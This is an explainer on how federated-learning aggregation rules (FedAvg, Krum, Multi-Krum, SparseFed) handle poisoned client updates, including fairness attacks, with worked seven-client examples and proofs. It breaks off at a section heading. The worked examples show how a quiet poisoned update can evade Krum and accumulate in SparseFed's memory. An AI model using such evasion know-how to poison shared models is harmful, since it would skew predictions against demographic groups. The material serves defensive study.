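# Robust aggregation rules in federated learning: how SparseFed, Krum, LoMar and FLDetector handle poisoned updates

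## What does the server see, and what can it do about a poisoned update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server keeps the shared model. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. Google introduced the technique in 2016 and has used it for next-word prediction on Android phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists Apple's speech recognition for Siri, hospitals that train together on medical records, and banks that train fraud detectors.

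Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot check how a client produced its update. A malicious client can send a poisoned update, a set of changes chosen to harm the shared model. The server's main defence is its aggregation rule, which combines the clients' updates into one change to the model. Researchers designed Krum, SparseFed, LoMar and FLDetector to limit the harm from poisoned updates. In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) tested all four against an attack that widens the gap between demographic groups while accuracy stays high.

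### One round of training

The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ then makes one or more passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with slightly different parameters $w^k$. The difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$ is the client's update. The server combines the updates like this:

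$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ counts the examples of all the selected clients together, so a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. Then the next round begins. (McMahan and colleagues average the trained models instead of the updates, which comes to the same thing because the weights add up to 1. In the simplest variant each client computes a single gradient and sends that, and "update" covers this case too.)

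One of the small image classifiers in the FedAvg experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, so an update for it is a list of about 1.7 million numbers. The client also reports $n_k$, its number of training examples. The server receives no examples, labels, or record of which demographic groups the people in the data belong to, and it can't rerun the training to check whether the update follows from the data.

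The update vector carries traces of the client's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if the user typed a certain word. The non-zero entries of one update then show which words the user recently typed. This is a privacy problem, but the traces give a defender little help against poisoning, since a client can fabricate them along with the rest of its update.

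McMahan and colleagues note that a deployed system would have to deal with clients that send corrupted updates, but they leave this outside their scope. FedAvg offers no protection against such clients. It takes a weighted sum of the updates, so a client with a weight of 1/100 can move the average by any vector $v$ by adding $100v$ to an honest update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes an attack that works this way, called model replacement, in which one scaled-up update replaces the whole shared model with the attacker's.

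An update that large ought to stand out, and the server could easily catch every poisoned update this way if honest updates agreed with one another. How much they agree depends on the data. Clients have i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data when each client's examples look like random draws from one common pool. Each client's average loss then equals, in expectation, the loss over everybody's data, and honest updates differ only through sampling noise. Real clients' data is rarely i.i.d. One person's messages are a poor sample of what the population types, and a hospital sees patients from its own district. With such non-i.i.d. data, McMahan and colleagues allow that a client's local loss could be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the global loss. Clients start the round from the same $w_t$ but train toward different optima, so their models move further apart with every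 local step before they send their updates.

*Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) reviews results showing that this drift persists even when every client takes part and computes its gradients on all its data, although FedAvg can still converge under certain assumptions. *ProDiGy* (2025) points out that severe differences in clients' data can resemble an attack and degrade the model even when no client is malicious. Many robust rules assume that honest updates are close together. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) observes that when they aren't, a rule may reject a useful update from an unusual client or accept a malicious one that looks like an honest outlier.

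### What the attacker wants

An attacker can falsify a client's data and then train as instructed, or edit the update vector directly. The server receives a vector in both cases, so the attacker's aim matters more here than the method.

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model bad at everything. In a sign-flipping attack, for instance, the client computes an honest gradient $g$ but sends $-\lambda g$, with $\lambda > 0$, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classes attacks as untargeted if they lower overall performance or stop training from converging. If such an attack works, anyone who tracks the model's accuracy will notice.

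Other attackers target only chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misread inputs that contain a trigger while it behaves normally on the rest. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. Accuracy on a clean test set doesn't reveal a backdoor, so researchers separately measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker intended.

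A fairness attack makes the model treat demographic groups more unequally while overall accuracy stays high. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, state it as a constrained problem, in which the malicious client maximises the disparity between groups subject to its accuracy staying within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the honest level. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, fold both parts into one training objective,

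$$\min_w \; \ell(w) - \lambda\, M(w)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $M$ measures the gap between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker will give up on the first for the sake of the second. The loss term matters for concealment, because it pulls the malicious client towards roughly the update an honest client would have sent.

One malicious client may be enough to make a model unfair. In the experiments of *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), a single client created a large difference in accuracy between subpopulations. Meerza and Liu suggest that an attacker might want to skew loan decisions, make recommendations favour some sellers over others, or discredit a criminal justice system by making its models unfair.

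Trivedi and colleagues count fairness poisoning as a kind of targeted attack, which seems right, but unlike a backdoor it has no trigger to look for. The people who get worse predictions are ordinary members of a group with ordinary inputs. They are already in the test set, but the average loss hides their higher losses.

### How a gap widens unseen

Take a classifier that answers yes or no. Write $Y$ for the truth, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $G$ for a person's group, A or B. The equal opportunity gap compares the two groups' true positive rates, the share of real positives that the model finds:

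$$\left|\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = A, Y = 1) - \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = B, Y = 1)\right|$$

In lending, this is the difference between the groups in the share of people who get a loan, among those who would repay it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the idea in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as a relaxation of equalized odds, which also requires the groups to have equal false positive rates. Meerza and Liu use EOD for the equal opportunity difference, while Kasyap and colleagues use it for equalized odds, so two figures labelled EOD may not measure the same thing.

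The demographic parity gap compares how often the model makes positive predictions, without using the true labels. Kasyap and colleagues take the difference between the two groups' rates, whereas Meerza and Liu take the difference between one group's rate and the overall rate. If group B makes up a share $b$ of the population, group A's rate differs from the overall rate by $b$ times the difference between the groups, so with groups of equal size the second version is half the first.

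Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. A perfect predictor also violates it whenever the groups differ in how many true positives they contain. The equal opportunity gap is zero for a perfect predictor, so an increase in that gap is easier to interpret as harm.

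Suppose that 1,000 people are true positives and 10% of them are in group B. A fairness attack changes the true positive rates as follows.

| | Positives | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 810 (0.90) | 828 (0.92) |
| Group B | 100 | 80 (0.80) | 60 (0.60) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 890 (0.890) | 888 (0.888) |

The gap between the groups has more than tripled, from 0.10 to 0.32, but the overall rate has changed by only 0.002 because twenty people in group B lost a correct answer while eighteen in group A gained one. The overall rate here is 0.9 times A's rate plus 0.1 times B's, so a one-point gain for A offsets a nine-point loss for B. If B were smaller, its losses would affect the overall rate even less.

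Accuracy changes even less, because it also counts the negatives. The Adult dataset, a set of census records widely used in fairness research, has three negatives for every positive. At that ratio, the two extra misses are spread over 4,000 people, so accuracy drops by 0.05 percentage points if the false positives stay the same. If the server has a test set but no group labels, that drop would look like noise.

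Kasyap and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice on the Adult dataset. With FedAvg and one malicious client, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.371 to 0.443, while accuracy also rose, from 0.708 to 0.724. The harm isn't always hidden, though. When they divided the data among clients according to the sensitive attribute, the same attack cut accuracy from 0.723 to 0.596, an obvious drop that they attributed to severe class imbalance in that set-up.

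### Shrink, select or reject

A server that receives only vectors has few options, and most of them change the model by a weighted sum $\sum_k a_k \Delta_k$, where the aggregation rule sets the coefficients $a_k$. FedAvg sets $a_k = n_k/n$ regardless of the update's contents. A defence makes the coefficients depend on the updates themselves.

SparseFed clips updates, which means scaling down any update whose L2 norm (the ordinary length of a vector) exceeds a limit $M$. In the formula, clipping multiplies $a_k$ by $M/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2$ for a long update and leaves it unchanged for a short one, so every client, including the attacker, still has some influence on the combined update. SparseFed then sets most coordinates of the combined update to zero, a step that no choice of $a_k$ can express.

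Krum selects the one update that lies nearest to its neighbours, giving it a coefficient of 1 and all the others 0. In the basic version, the server therefore uses only one client's update to produce the next model and discards the others from that round, honest or not.

LoMar and FLDetector score each client and reject those that look malicious. LoMar bases its score on how densely other updates lie around a client's update in the same round, whereas FLDetector checks whether a client's updates are consistent with its own past updates. The risk is a false positive, where an honest client with unusual data may lose all influence on the model.

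Zhang and colleagues divide the field into robust aggregation, which tries to compute a reliable result even when some updates are malicious, and outlier detection, which finds and removes the malicious updates. Under this division, LoMar and FLDetector are outlier detection methods. The categories overlap, since Krum also discards nearly every update, and "robust aggregation" here refers to all four methods. Papers in the area also use the term "Byzantine-robust", where a Byzantine client is one that may send anything.

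The server bases these decisions on vectors from the current round or earlier ones, not on group membership. It can therefore detect a fairness attack only if the attack makes the geometry or history of the updates unusual.

### Robust aggregation is not secure aggregation

Robust aggregation limits what a bad client can do to the model. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that limit what the server can learn about a client. Despite its name, it does not protect the model from bad clients.

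In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. The first and second share the mask 20, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 11. The first client sends 5 + 20 + 3 = 28, the second sends 7 − 20 + 11 = −2, and the third sends 9 − 3 − 11 = −5. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 21, without seeing the original numbers. The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a fixed number, which makes each masked value look completely random, and has extra steps to handle phones that drop out halfway. In plain federated learning, clients send their updates in clear text (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026, *DisAgg*), and the server can inspect each one.

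The two aims conflict, as *FORTA* (2025) notes, because the server must see updates to resist malicious clients, but privacy requires hiding them. Krum and LoMar have to compare individual vectors, FLDetector has to follow each client from round to round, and clipping needs at least the length of every update. A server that holds only the sum can do none of this. Cryptography offers partial remedies. In some protocols, clients prove that a hidden update respects a length limit, which would be enough for clipping. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and runs Krum itself on encrypted updates, dividing the work among several servers, at least one of which must be honest.

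The four rules assume that clients compute updates and the server reads them, so whether they can run depends on the deployment. Google's older system for its Android keyboard used secure aggregation on the gradients that phones uploaded. Its replacement, which Daly and colleagues describe, has phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware, where the training happens. The operator cannot read an individual client's update in either system. The newer design also changes what an attacker can do, since a phone could still submit false data but would no longer compute the gradient itself.

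Meerza and Liu call SparseFed, Krum, LoMar and FLDetector "secure aggregation", but they mean robust aggregation. Their finding that the attack survives "secure aggregation" therefore applies to rules that operate on individual updates, not to cryptographic masking.

### Seven clients

A case with two parameters is small enough to work through by hand. Seven clients hold equal amounts of data, so FedAvg takes a plain mean of their updates. Six clients are honest, and the seventh sends either a loud poisoned update, P, or a quiet one, Q.

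| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| h1 | (1.0, 0.2) |
| h2 | (0.9, −0.1) |
| h3 | (1.1, 0.0) |
| h4 | (1.2, 0.1) |
| h5 | (0.8, 0.1) |
| h6 | (1.0, −0.2) |
| seventh client, loud | P = (−3, 4) |
| seventh client, quiet | Q = (1.0, 0.3) |

Suppose the first coordinate drives the model's accuracy. The second barely affects accuracy, but raising it widens the gap between two demographic groups. The honest clients' updates all raise the first coordinate by about 1. Their values for the second scatter around zero because the clients have somewhat different data.

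The mean of the six honest updates is (1.0, 0.017). With P included, FedAvg gives (0.43, 0.59), so the model makes less than half the progress it should and the gap coordinate jumps. P is also easy to spot because its length is 5, while the honest updates have lengths between about 0.8 and 1.2.

When the attacker sends Q, FedAvg gives (1.0, 0.057). Progress on accuracy is the same as without the attacker, but the push on the gap coordinate is more than three times as large. Q's length is 1.04, in the middle of the honest range, and its L2 distance from h1 is 0.1, less than the 0.14 between the closest pairs of honest updates. The harm in one round is small, but the attacker can send a similar update every time the server picks the attacker's client.

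## How does Krum choose one update, and what does its guarantee promise?

FedAvg included both P and Q in the shared model because it weights each update without regard to its contents. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proved that no rule of this kind can withstand even one malicious client, and proposed Krum instead.

The impossibility proof is short. Suppose the server outputs $\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$ with fixed, non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and client $n$ wants the output to be some vector $u$. The client sends

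$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(u - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

and everything except $u$ cancels. In the seven-client case the honest updates add up to (6.0, 0.1). If the seventh client sends (−6.0, 6.9), FedAvg returns exactly (0, 1), which is no progress on accuracy and a large push on the gap coordinate. Hitting $u$ exactly requires knowing everyone else's update, but an attacker with a decent estimate would land close to it.

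The theorem covers only fixed weights. Krum's weights depend on the updates, so the attacker cannot solve for the right vector in the same way.

### The rule

Two colluding clients can defeat a simple rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That rule selects the update nearest to the overall mean, which an attacker can move. One client sends a huge vector that drags the mean far away, and the other sends an update that sits on the dragged mean.

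Another rule, minimum diameter averaging, compares every subset of $n - f$ updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number that may be malicious. It averages the subset whose two most distant updates are closest together. This rule has strong guarantees, but with 100 clients and $f = 10$ it must compare about 17 trillion subsets. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) ran it only in experiments small enough to make the search practical.

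Krum looks at each update's near neighbours, which is much cheaper:

1. Compute the squared L2 distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client $i$, add up the $n - f - 2$ smallest distances to other clients. This is the client's score, $s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_2^2$, where $N_i$ is the set of those nearest neighbours.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

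The original analysis needs $2f + 2 < n$, so 100 clients allow an $f$ of at most 48. With $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, each score covers a client's 88 nearest neighbours. A malicious client has at most nine accomplices, so at least 79 of its 88 neighbours are honest. If the ten attackers submit similar updates far from everyone else's, those 79 long distances make their scores too high to be selected. An honest client has 89 honest peers, enough to fill its 88 neighbour places, so distant attackers can't raise its score.

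The server has to choose $f$ in advance, and a value that is too low undermines this argument. The Krum code in Flower, a software framework for federated learning, sets the number of malicious clients to 0 by default. Each score then covers $n - 2$ neighbours. If two clients are malicious, an honest client has only $n - 3$ honest peers, so every honest client's score includes at least one malicious update.

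Step 1 takes most of the computing time. It calculates a distance for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of updates, and each distance runs over all $d$ parameters, so the whole procedure takes time of order $n^2(d + \log n)$. For 100 clients and the 1.66-million-parameter classifier from the FedAvg experiments, that means 4,950 distances and about 8 billion subtractions per round. Running time grows only linearly with model size, which matters because $d$ is usually far larger than $n$.

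### Krum on the seven clients

With $n = 7$ and $f = 1$, each score is the sum of four distances. The table also gives the scores for the six honest clients alone, again with $f = 1$. Each of those scores is the sum of three distances.

| Client | Score with P | Score with Q | Score without a seventh client |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| h2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| h3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
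| h4 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| h5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| h6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| seventh client | 124.92 | 0.27 | – |

P's score is hundreds of times higher than any honest update's, so Krum does not select it and outputs h3, which is (1.1, 0.0). An attacker could not change this result by making P longer or pointing it elsewhere.

Q scores 0.27, better than three of the six honest clients. Krum doesn't choose Q, but Q changes which honest update wins. Without a seventh client, h2 and h3 tie for first and h1 comes third. Q's squared distance from h1 is only 0.01, so it replaces h2, at 0.10, among h1's four nearest neighbours. That lowers h1's score from 0.25 to 0.16, just below h3's 0.17. Krum therefore outputs h1, which is (1.0, 0.2), the honest update with the largest value on the gap coordinate.

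With Q present, FedAvg's output was (1.0, 0.057), so in this round Krum moves the gap coordinate more than three times as far as using no defence would. Some of that difference comes from relying on one client, because a single update is usually more lopsided than an average. But the attacker controls the direction in which the chosen update is skewed, and can exploit this again in later rounds.

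Krum discards six updates here, and five of them are honest, so rejection doesn't indicate that an update looked malicious. For the same reason, an experiment in which Krum rarely selects the attacker's update doesn't show that Krum can identify it as malicious. The scores are more informative, and Q's score makes it look more ordinary than h4, h5 or h6.

### Multi-Krum

Throwing away almost every honest update is wasteful. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the $m$ updates with the lowest ones, so Krum is the case $m = 1$. Flower's Multi-Krum code is written this way, and its Krum simply asks for one client. (Flower measures distances between the clients' trained models. These equal the distances between their updates, because everyone started from the same $w_t$.)

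The value of $m$ varies between sources. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) describes Multi-Krum as keeping roughly $n - f$ updates, while the default in the code library behind Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum* is $n - f - 2$.

Farhadkhani and colleagues derived convergence rates for a slightly modified Krum and for several rules that filter the updates and then average the rest. When very few clients are malicious, the rates for the filter-and-average rules improve as more clients join, as in ordinary training, but the rate for the modified Krum gets worse. They suggest that this is because Krum has no averaging step to reduce noise, so the noise of a single client goes straight into the model.

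On the seven clients, Multi-Krum with $m = 6$ drops P and returns the honest mean, (1.0, 0.017). With Q present, it keeps Q and drops h6, the honest client with the highest score. The output is then (1.0, 0.1), with a gap coordinate nearly twice FedAvg's. It is higher because h6's −0.2 was the most negative value on that coordinate.

A smaller $m$ doesn't necessarily fix this. With $m = 4$, Multi-Krum keeps h1, h3, h2 and Q, and the output is again (1.0, 0.1). The server excludes Q only if it averages three or fewer updates.

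### The original guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues described Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method in which each client sends a noisy estimate of the gradient. Their definition of resilience assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution with mean $g$, the true gradient. An aggregation rule with output $F$ is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if, whatever $f$ malicious clients send,

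$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g \rangle \;\ge\; (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\lVert g \rVert_2^2 \;>\; 0$$

for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees. In words, the expected output has to keep a positive component along the true gradient. A second condition limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of those of an honest gradient, so that rare enormous outputs can't derail training.

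Krum satisfies the definition if honest gradients are close enough together. Let $v$ be the root-mean-square distance of an honest gradient from $g$. The condition is $\eta\, v < \lVert g \rVert_2$, where

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n - 2f - 2}\right)}$$

and then $\sin\alpha = \eta v / \lVert g \rVert_2$. For $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, $\eta$ is about 20.8, so a typical honest gradient may stray from the true one by less than 5% of the true gradient's length. That is hard to satisfy when clients compute gradients on small batches. It gets harder as training goes on, because $g$ shrinks towards zero and the noise usually doesn't. Farhadkhani and colleagues count this "vanishing variance" among the assumptions that are often violated in practice, and the assumption of a common distribution already rules out non-i.i.d. data.

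Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only convergence, and training can converge to a bad model. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, two of whom had worked on Krum, argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that convergence "is not enough" when a model has many parameters. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, so training can converge to many different models, and the attacker can influence which. *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) calls this kind of guarantee weak resilience, since malicious clients may still heavily influence the final model.

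### A bound that holds for any set of updates

Later work replaced the assumptions about gradients with a property of the aggregation rule alone. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule $F$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any subset $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert_2^2$$

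where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. The left side is the squared error, measured from the mean the server would like to have. On the right is $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean.

For a slightly adapted Krum, Allouah and colleagues proved the inequality with

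$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right)$$

The adapted version leaves out the $f$ most distant updates when it computes a score, while the original leaves out $f + 1$. The adapted version needs only $n > 2f$. With 100 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for $f = 10$ and 10.5 for $f = 30$.

The proof follows the intuition behind the rule. Write $V$ for the spread of the honest updates.

1. An honest update's score is at most its total squared distance to all honest updates. Averaged over the honest clients, that total is $2(n-f)V$. The winner has the lowest score of all, so its score can't exceed this average.
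2. The winner's score covers $n - f$ updates, counting itself, and there are $n - f$ honest ones. Out of $n$ clients, two groups of that size must share at least $n - 2f$ members.
3. For each shared member $i$, the winner's squared distance from the honest mean is at most twice its squared distance from $\Delta_i$ plus twice the squared distance from $\Delta_i$ to the honest mean. Summing over the shared members gives a total of at most $4(n-f)V + 2(n-f)V$.
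4. Dividing by $n - 2f$ gives $6\frac{n-f}{n-2f}V$, which is the stated bound.

Nothing in this argument requires the winner to be honest. It shows that the winner is near the honest mean, whoever sent it.

How near the output must be to the honest mean depends on how spread out the honest updates are. In the seven-client case, $V$ is 0.035 and $\kappa$ is 7.2, so the permitted squared error is 0.25, and the output may lie up to 0.5 from the honest mean. Q lies 0.28 away, so Krum could output Q in every round and still meet its guarantee. An output of (1.0, 0.5) would also meet it, even though its gap coordinate is 30 times that of the honest mean. If the honest updates were twice as far apart, the permitted distance would double.

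So the guarantee rules out P, however the attacker varies it, but not an update that lies within the spread of the honest updates. It also ignores the direction of an error, so 0.3 along the accuracy coordinate counts the same as 0.3 along the gap coordinate.

Allouah and colleagues turned the inequality into a statement about training. If each client computes its gradient on all its data and the loss is smooth, then after $T$ steps

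$$\lVert \nabla L_H(\hat w) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + O(1/T)$$

where $L_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\hat w$ is the final model, and $G^2$ limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ. More training shrinks only the last term. With $\kappa = 6.75$, the other term stays at $27G^2$, so clients with very different data leave room for a poor model (and Krum does fail to converge in some experiments with non-i.i.d. data). Even a gradient of zero would only mean that small changes can't reduce the average honest loss to first order, and that average can hide a gap between groups.

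### How much better could a rule do?

Some error is unavoidable because the server can't tell malicious clients from honest clients with unusual data. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and 10 send 1, with $f = 10$. If the ten that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients agree perfectly, so the permitted error is zero and the rule has to return 0. But those ten might be honest, and ten of the clients that sent 0 might be malicious. The honest mean would then be 0.11, but the server receives the same numbers, so the rule still returns 0. Allouah and colleagues used this case to show that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 here.

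Krum's $\kappa$ stays well above that floor even when very few clients are malicious. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send +1, and one malicious client also sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but Krum returns +1 because the malicious update makes that group slightly larger. The result is the same with more honest clients, as long as they split equally. The squared error equals the spread of the honest updates, so $\kappa$ must be at least 1, while the floor for any rule in this case is about 0.01.

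*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) tightened these results and extended them to Multi-Krum. The paper defines $\kappa^\star$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the inequality holds, which gives each rule a single number, and bounds it from above and below. It uses the adapted score, as Allouah and colleagues do. Its formulas give the following values for 100 clients.

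| Bound on $\kappa^\star$ | $f = 10$ | $f = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, upper (Allouah and colleagues) | 6.75 | 10.5 |
| Krum, upper (Bareilles and colleagues) | 6.56 | 10.2 |
| Krum, lower | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| Multi-Krum with $m = n - f$, upper | 2.62 | 7.79 |
| Multi-Krum with $m = n - f$, lower | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Any rule, lower | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Multi-Krum's upper bound is never worse than Krum's, and with ten malicious clients it is much better. This fits several experiments, cited by Bareilles and colleagues, in which Multi-Krum beats Krum. The bounds don't quite prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, because the ranges of possible coefficients overlap. With $f = 10$, Krum's true coefficient could be 1.5 and Multi-Krum's 2.5. The formula for Multi-Krum's bound also improves on Krum's only when the server averages enough updates, at least $m = 39$ when $n = 100$ and $f = 10$.

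Bareilles and colleagues call this the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The bounds on $\kappa^\star$ are new, but the claim seems slightly overstated because *AGGREGATHOR* had already proved a form of Byzantine resilience for Multi-Krum. Farhadkhani and colleagues had also covered a close variant under a related definition, which bounds the error in terms of the largest distance between two honest updates.

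The lower bound for Multi-Krum comes from a case that resembles the problem with h6 and Q. With $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, eighty honest clients send 0 and ten honest clients send −1. The ten malicious clients send 0.99, which is slightly closer to 0 than the honest outliers are, and on the opposite side. Multi-Krum with $m = 90$ drops the ten updates with the highest scores, which are the honest ones at −1. It averages the rest and returns 0.11, while the honest mean is −0.11.

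## How does SparseFed limit an update it never rejects?

In that last case, Multi-Krum dropped ten honest outliers and kept the ten attackers. SparseFed can't make this mistake because it never drops a client. Instead, the server limits the length (norm) of each update and how many of the model's parameters can change in a round. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) designed SparseFed for training across many thousands of phones, where honest updates differ so much that being an outlier is weak evidence of an attack.

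### One round of SparseFed

The selected clients train as usual, and the server then takes five steps:

1. Clip each update to a maximum length $L$. Client $i$'s update becomes $\Delta_i \cdot \min(1,\, L/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2)$, which keeps its direction.
2. Take the plain average $u_t$ of the clipped updates.
3. Add $u_t$ to a memory vector $W$, which has one entry per parameter and starts at zero.
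4. Find the $k$ entries of $W$ with the largest absolute values. Change only those $k$ parameters of the model, by the amounts in $W$ times a learning rate.
5. Reset those $k$ entries of $W$ to zero and keep the rest for the next round.

The average in step 2 ignores how much data each client reports, so an attacker can't increase its weight by claiming a large dataset. Unlike Krum, SparseFed doesn't require the server to guess how many clients are malicious. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, their combined contribution to the average has a length of at most $fL/n$, whatever they send.

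Clipping and top-$k$ sparsification (step 4) together should put an attacker in a dilemma. The server applies only the largest coordinates, so the attacker's changes must be large to reach the model, but clipping limits the update's total length. With $L = 5$, an update concentrated on 1,000 coordinates can put about 0.16 on each. An update spread evenly over all 6.57 million parameters of one network in the experiments can put only 0.002 on each. Panda and colleagues argue that attackers want to move the model in different directions from most honest clients, so the coordinates they need will usually miss the top $k$.

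Researchers already used clipping on its own as a defence, and how well it works depends on $L$. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, attackers tried to make the model misclassify 500 chosen images. They succeeded on all of them at $L = 10$, on 13.6% at $L = 5$ and on 1.4% at $L = 1$. But the model's accuracy was only 69% at $L = 1$, compared with 83% at $L = 5$. When attackers who knew the limit all sent the same poisoned update, trained to stay within $L = 5$, they succeeded on every image against clipping alone.

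A fixed limit also gets looser relative to honest updates as training goes on, because learning rates usually fall towards the end and honest updates shrink with them. An attacker who still sends an update of length $L$ can then outweigh an honest client hundreds of times over. Panda and colleagues suggest lowering $L$ along with the learning rate.

Sparsification without clipping also fails, because the attacker can scale up a poisoned update until its coordinates fill the top $k$. In the experiments, attackers who did this flipped the labels of all their target images.

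The server keeps everything outside the top $k$ in memory because a parameter that needs many small changes might otherwise never move. The small changes add up there until they are large enough to apply. Panda and colleagues proved that SparseFed therefore converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, provided that there are no attackers and each client makes a single local pass. But small poisoned changes also add up in the memory, just as honest ones do.

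### SparseFed on the seven clients

Suppose the clipping limit $L$ is 1.25, just above the length of the longest honest update (1.20). The loud update P = (−3, 4) has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to a quarter of that, (−0.75, 1.0). The seven updates then average (0.75, 0.157), compared with (0.43, 0.59) under FedAvg. With $k = 1$ and a learning rate of 1, the server applies 0.75 on the accuracy coordinate and stores 0.157 on the gap coordinate.

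The quiet update Q = (1.0, 0.3) has length 1.04, so clipping doesn't change it. The average is (1.0, 0.057), the same as under FedAvg. In the first round the server applies only the 1.0, so the model's gap coordinate doesn't move.

If the clients send the same updates every round, though, the stored amount grows:

| Round | Memory before selection | Applied to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.057) | (1.0, 0) |
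| 2 | (1.0, 0.114) | (1.0, 0) |
| 17 | (1.0, 0.971) | (1.0, 0) |
| 18 | (1.0, 1.029) | (0, 1.029) |
| 19 | (2.0, 0.057) | (2.0, 0) |

In round 18 the gap coordinate is the larger of the two, so the server applies all 18 rounds of accumulated updates to it at once, which puts it where FedAvg would have. With P, the same thing happens in round 5. The memory delays a small, steady push but does not discard it.

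This is an inference from the algorithm, not an experimental result. Real updates vary between rounds, but the random differences partly cancel in the memory, while a push that always has the same sign keeps adding up. Honest clients would counteract that push only if it raised their own loss, and a change on the gap coordinate barely does.

Momentum can shorten the delay. In their experiments, Panda and colleagues keep a running total of the updates. Each round they take 90% of the previous total, add the new average, and add the result to the memory. They also reset a coordinate's momentum once the server has applied that coordinate's update. The accuracy coordinate's momentum therefore restarts every round, while the gap coordinate's momentum keeps building as it waits. By the same arithmetic as before, Q's push then reaches the model in round 6, with a size of 1.02. Six rounds of plain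 FedAvg would have moved the gap coordinate by 0.34.

A very small $k$ can delay parts of an update past the end of training. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 2,400 rounds, so with $k = 1{,}000$ the server makes 2.4 million changes to individual parameters. The network has 6.57 million parameters, so at least 63% of them never change, and whatever the memory still holds for them when training ends is lost. With $k = 50{,}000$, the server makes enough changes to update each parameter 18 times on average.

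On these seven clients, SparseFed is weaker than Krum against P but stronger against Q. Krum excludes P completely, while SparseFed lets a quarter of it through. Against Q, Krum moves the gap coordinate by 0.2 in a round, and SparseFed moves it by an average of 0.057 a round.

### Running on a sum the server can't take apart

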